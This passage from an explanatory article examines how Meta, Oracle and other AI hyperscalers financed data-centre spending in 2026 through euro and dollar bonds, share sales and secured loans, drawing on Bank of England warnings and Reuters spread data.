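Euro funds may also have had more room for Meta's debt. Presumably few held much of it, so limits on lending to a single company would seldom have stopped them from buying. The record is consistent with American investors being tired of Meta's bonds, and the high spread suggests that European investors were also wary of its credit.

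Meta's euro coupons, between 4.3% and 6.4%, were lower than its dollar coupons mostly because euro interest rates were lower. Relative to market rates in each currency, Meta paid 15 to 20 basis points more in euros than in dollars on short and medium notes, and almost 100 more on the longest. Part of that last gap must come from the longer term, since the longest euro note runs for 38 years and the longest dollar note for 30.

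*Meta borrows €9bn in euros, at up to 6.4% until 2065* (Rijo, 2026) puts the yearly interest on the euro notes at about €479 million. The two November sales together raised about $25 billion, the same as in April, and cost roughly $1.5 billion a year in interest, only slightly more than April's $1.43 billion. Lower euro rates and shorter notes offset much of the increase in what lenders charged Meta for risk.

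### Did the hyperscalers borrow less?

Over the whole year they borrowed far more than before. Fitch counted about $277 billion of bonds from the five big hyperscalers by 11 November, up from about $108 billion in all of 2025 and less than $50 billion a year from 2020 to 2024, *KI-Anleihen* reports. The pace was very uneven, however. S&P had counted $115 billion by the end of March, and Microsoft, Oracle, Alphabet and Meta raised almost $67 billion in about a week from late October. Subtracting both from Fitch's total leaves the months in between:

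| Period in 2026 | Bonds sold | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| January to March | $115bn | $38bn |
| April to late October | about $95bn | about $14bn |
| Late October to 4 November | $67bn | – |

The middle figure is approximate because S&P and Fitch may not count the same debt. But S&P's total for 2025 was lower than Fitch's, so its first-quarter figure was probably lower too, which would mean the real slowdown was sharper.

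CoinGape reports that Microsoft's $25 billion sale at the end of October ended a pause of almost three months in large bond sales by technology companies. Other companies kept borrowing, and American companies as a whole had sold $1.88 trillion of investment-grade bonds by 4 November, already more than in any previous full year. The pause was limited to technology companies and came straight after two badly received sales, which fits the idea that fatigue slowed borrowing.

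The slowdown in borrowing does not prove that investor fatigue caused it. The hyperscalers had raised a great deal in the first quarter and may have needed less. Companies also tend to stay out of the market in the weeks before they publish results. Even in the slow months, the hyperscalers were borrowing faster than the 2025 average of $9 billion a month.

Investment did not slow. By October Meta had raised the low end of its forecast for 2026 capital expenditure to $135 billion, from $125 billion in April. Analysts expected the five hyperscalers to spend $772 billion in 2026 and more than $1 trillion in 2027, according to Fitch. The Wall Street Journal reported in July that AI companies preferred paying more to borrow over risking construction delays, although higher interest rates were making them reconsider the programme's total cost. In November Craig Brothers, a senior portfolio manager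 at Bel Air Investment Advisors, said that bond investors were trying to discipline the companies by charging them more, and that the companies were willing to pay.

The hyperscalers could afford to keep borrowing partly because so much of their debt was older and cheaper, according to the Czech newspaper e15's *Meta poprvé prodává dluhopisy v eurech*. Meta's three rounds of borrowing since October 2025 raised about $80 billion at an average of 5.6%, even though the last dollar notes cost 6.6%. The average will keep rising slowly if Meta continues to borrow at November's prices.

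Forecasters expected still more debt in 2027. JPMorgan predicted about $450 billion of investment-grade bonds linked to AI worldwide, up from $368 billion in 2026, and called the estimate "highly tentative". Fitch expected about $280 billion from the five hyperscalers, assuming they would borrow a quarter of what they invest.

### Shares, currencies and shorter notes

The clearest change in Meta's behaviour was its decision to sell shares. In late October it raised $25 billion from common stock and $12.5 billion from preferred shares, according to The Straits Times' *Meta eyes at least US$20 billion from potential bond offerings* (2026). Preferred shares usually pay a fixed dividend and rank ahead of common stock but behind bonds. Meta also planned to sell up to $60 billion of shares gradually on the open market.

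Meta raised roughly $63 billion in those two weeks, 60% of it by issuing shares. In the spring it had told analysts that it was increasing the proportion of debt in its funding to lower its average cost of capital. That policy depended on investors' willingness to lend at low spreads, which had weakened, though Meta was still borrowing. Pressure on its credit rating and negative free cash flow were also good reasons to issue shares, so the cost of debt does not fully explain the decision.

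Share sales protect lenders but leave existing shareholders with a smaller stake. Meta's shares were down 6.1% on 22 October, the day it introduced a new class of non-voting shares. Steve Sosnick of Interactive Brokers said investors saw the new class as a backdoor way to issue more stock.

Meta also borrowed for shorter periods. Notes of twenty years or more fell from 56% of the April sale to 30% of the November dollar sale, which included no forty-year note. The average length fell from about 20 years to 13. This saved money, since the longest notes had become the most expensive, but Meta will have to repay or refinance the debt sooner.

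Borrowing in other currencies is weaker evidence of a response to fatigue, because it began earlier. In March, Amazon raised €14.5 billion in the largest corporate bond sale ever in euros. Amazon and Alphabet sold $60 billion of bonds in several currencies in the twelve months to the middle of the year, according to a news story published by the stock exchange operator Euronext. Banks were encouraging such sales to keep the American market from becoming saturated. Meta, however, did not borrow in other currencies until its dollar debt had become expensive.

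The relief may not last. In mid-November the European Central Bank warned that hyperscalers already accounted for almost 8% of investment-grade euro bonds maturing in more than ten years, and that their growing presence could magnify losses if AI revenue falls short of expectations.

Companies were also choosing their dates more carefully. According to a Bloomberg account relayed by El Balad, an Egyptian news site, Meta's bankers prepared for its November sales by telephoning about 500 institutional investors in two days, a relatively large number. Susan Li, the chief financial officer, joined some of the calls. Meta then sold its dollar notes on the day of the midterm elections, which is unusual because markets tend to be nervous then. It judged waiting riskier, since a big Democratic win might bring tougher rules on data centres. The Democrats won both houses of Congress, and by Thursday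 technology shares were falling and spreads on technology bonds were rising.

The hyperscalers were also trying to avoid selling bonds at the same time, but four of them came to the market in about a week.

### Promises to stop borrowing

During those calls Meta told investors that it did not intend to sell more unsecured bonds before the second quarter of 2027. This assurance matters to buyers because someone who expects another $25 billion of notes in January may prefer to wait for them, and will worry that the new supply will push down the price of anything bought now.

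Meta's statement of intent covers only unsecured borrowing, and it isn't binding. Meta can still sign leases, support project bonds like Beignet's and sell shares. Other companies can also use their contracts with Meta to borrow.

Such statements can be unreliable. In February, Oracle said it planned to sell bonds only once in 2026, according to ITWeb's *Oracle eyes $50bn capital raise to drive cloud expansion* (2026). In November it sold another $10 billion of bonds.

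On 28 October Oracle said it would raise no more than $20 billion of additional financing through its 2030 financial year, half from debt and half from shares, according to CNA's *Oracle eases AI spending worries with plan to turn cash flow positive*. It expected capital expenditure to peak in the current financial year and the next. These commitments went further than anything Meta had offered, because they limited total fundraising and gave a date for spending to fall. Oracle's shares rose by more than 8%.

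Five days later Oracle announced that it was raising the whole $20 billion. It sold the shares 11.2% below their previous closing price, and the bonds carried coupons of 7% to 8.65%, according to Business Standard's *Oracle raises $20 billion through stock and bond sales*. Investors can tell fairly easily whether Oracle keeps its promise, because any further fundraising before 2030 would break it.

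Oracle's bond sale followed the same pattern as Meta's. Orders peaked at $38 billion, 3.8 times the amount sold, but Oracle had to pay 0.3 percentage points more than on its existing debt, according to The Daily Upside's *Oracle Raises Another $20 Billion in Debt and Equity*. In February, when Oracle set its record for orders, it had paid slightly less than on its existing debt.

In a Bloomberg story carried by Business Standard, John Lloyd, head of multi-sector credit at the fund manager Janus Henderson, said the hyperscalers had responded to higher financing costs by being more disciplined about capital expenditure and raising more money from shares. He is right that Meta and Oracle turned more to shares, but his point about discipline fits Oracle much better than Meta, which had raised the bottom of its spending forecast a week earlier.

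### The Bank of England's warning

The Bank of England was worried about what would happen if investors pulled back suddenly. Its *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, described the financing of AI as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and said that stress in one area had become more likely to spread to others.

"Circular" refers to companies that finance their own customers. Nvidia, for example, sells chips to AI companies and also guarantees some of the debts and rents of businesses that use its chips. If demand for AI falls, Nvidia could lose sales and have to pay on its guarantees at the same time.

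The Bank of England expected hyperscalers to issue more than $305 billion of bonds in 2026, around 8% of all investment-grade corporate issuance, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). Business Standard's *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks* reports that the Bank also put hyperscalers' total financial exposure at more than $4 trillion and noted that some private credit funds had become choosier about data-centre deals. The Bank warned that if one borrower gets into trouble, lenders may become stricter with similar projects.

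The Bank thought that AI investment might itself be helping to push up interest rates around the world by adding to the demand for capital. This complicates the division of Meta's costs into Treasury yields and spreads, because some of the rise in Treasury yields, which looks unrelated to the hyperscalers, could partly result from their own investment. The Bank did not estimate the size of this effect, and it gave far more weight to energy prices and the conflict in the Middle East.

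It reported that spillovers between markets had been limited so far, and it did not describe a crisis. On the same day, the Bank set out plans to lower British banks' capital requirements.

### Who could still borrow in December

Reuters compared the spreads on 110 AI-related bonds due between 2029 and 2033 with their levels three months before. CNA's *AI debt selloff exposes growing divide in financing its growth* carried the results on 2 December. These are the median increases, in basis points:

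| Borrower | Increase in spread over three months |
|---|---|
| Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft | 15 |
| Chipmakers | 30 |
| Data-centre projects | 118 |
| Oracle | 178 |
| CoreWeave, unsecured bonds | 557 |

These numbers are far apart because investors were more wary of borrowers that depended on future rent than of those with large existing profits. The tenant also mattered. Spreads rose by 61 basis points on bonds for a data centre leased to Amazon and by 290 on bonds for a campus leased to CoreWeave.

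The table makes Meta's position look better than its own sales did, because it covers only fairly short bonds, combines Meta with three companies that investors trusted more, and starts in September, after the sell-off in July. Oracle's position was much worse. Matthew Rees, head of global bond strategies at L&G, said that weaker investment-grade borrowers such as Oracle and SpaceX were trading like companies rated single-B, well into junk, according to UA.News' *Creditors scrutinize Big Tech's AI debt more closely*. Rees blamed both their finances and the amount of debt on sale.

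CoreWeave had almost lost the ability to borrow without collateral. Its bonds due in 2032 traded below 75 cents on the dollar, at a yield of about 16.7%. Yet in early December its banks were offering investors a $4.3 billion loan at only 3.25 percentage points above a benchmark rate, according to The Business Times' *CoreWeave kicks off sale of US$4.3 billion loan tied to Meta*. The collateral was AI chips that CoreWeave will use to serve Meta under a long contract, and the banks expected the loan to get an investment-grade rating. Meta had promised not to sell unsecured bonds until at least the spring, but its commitment to pay for computing power was still helping other companies borrow.
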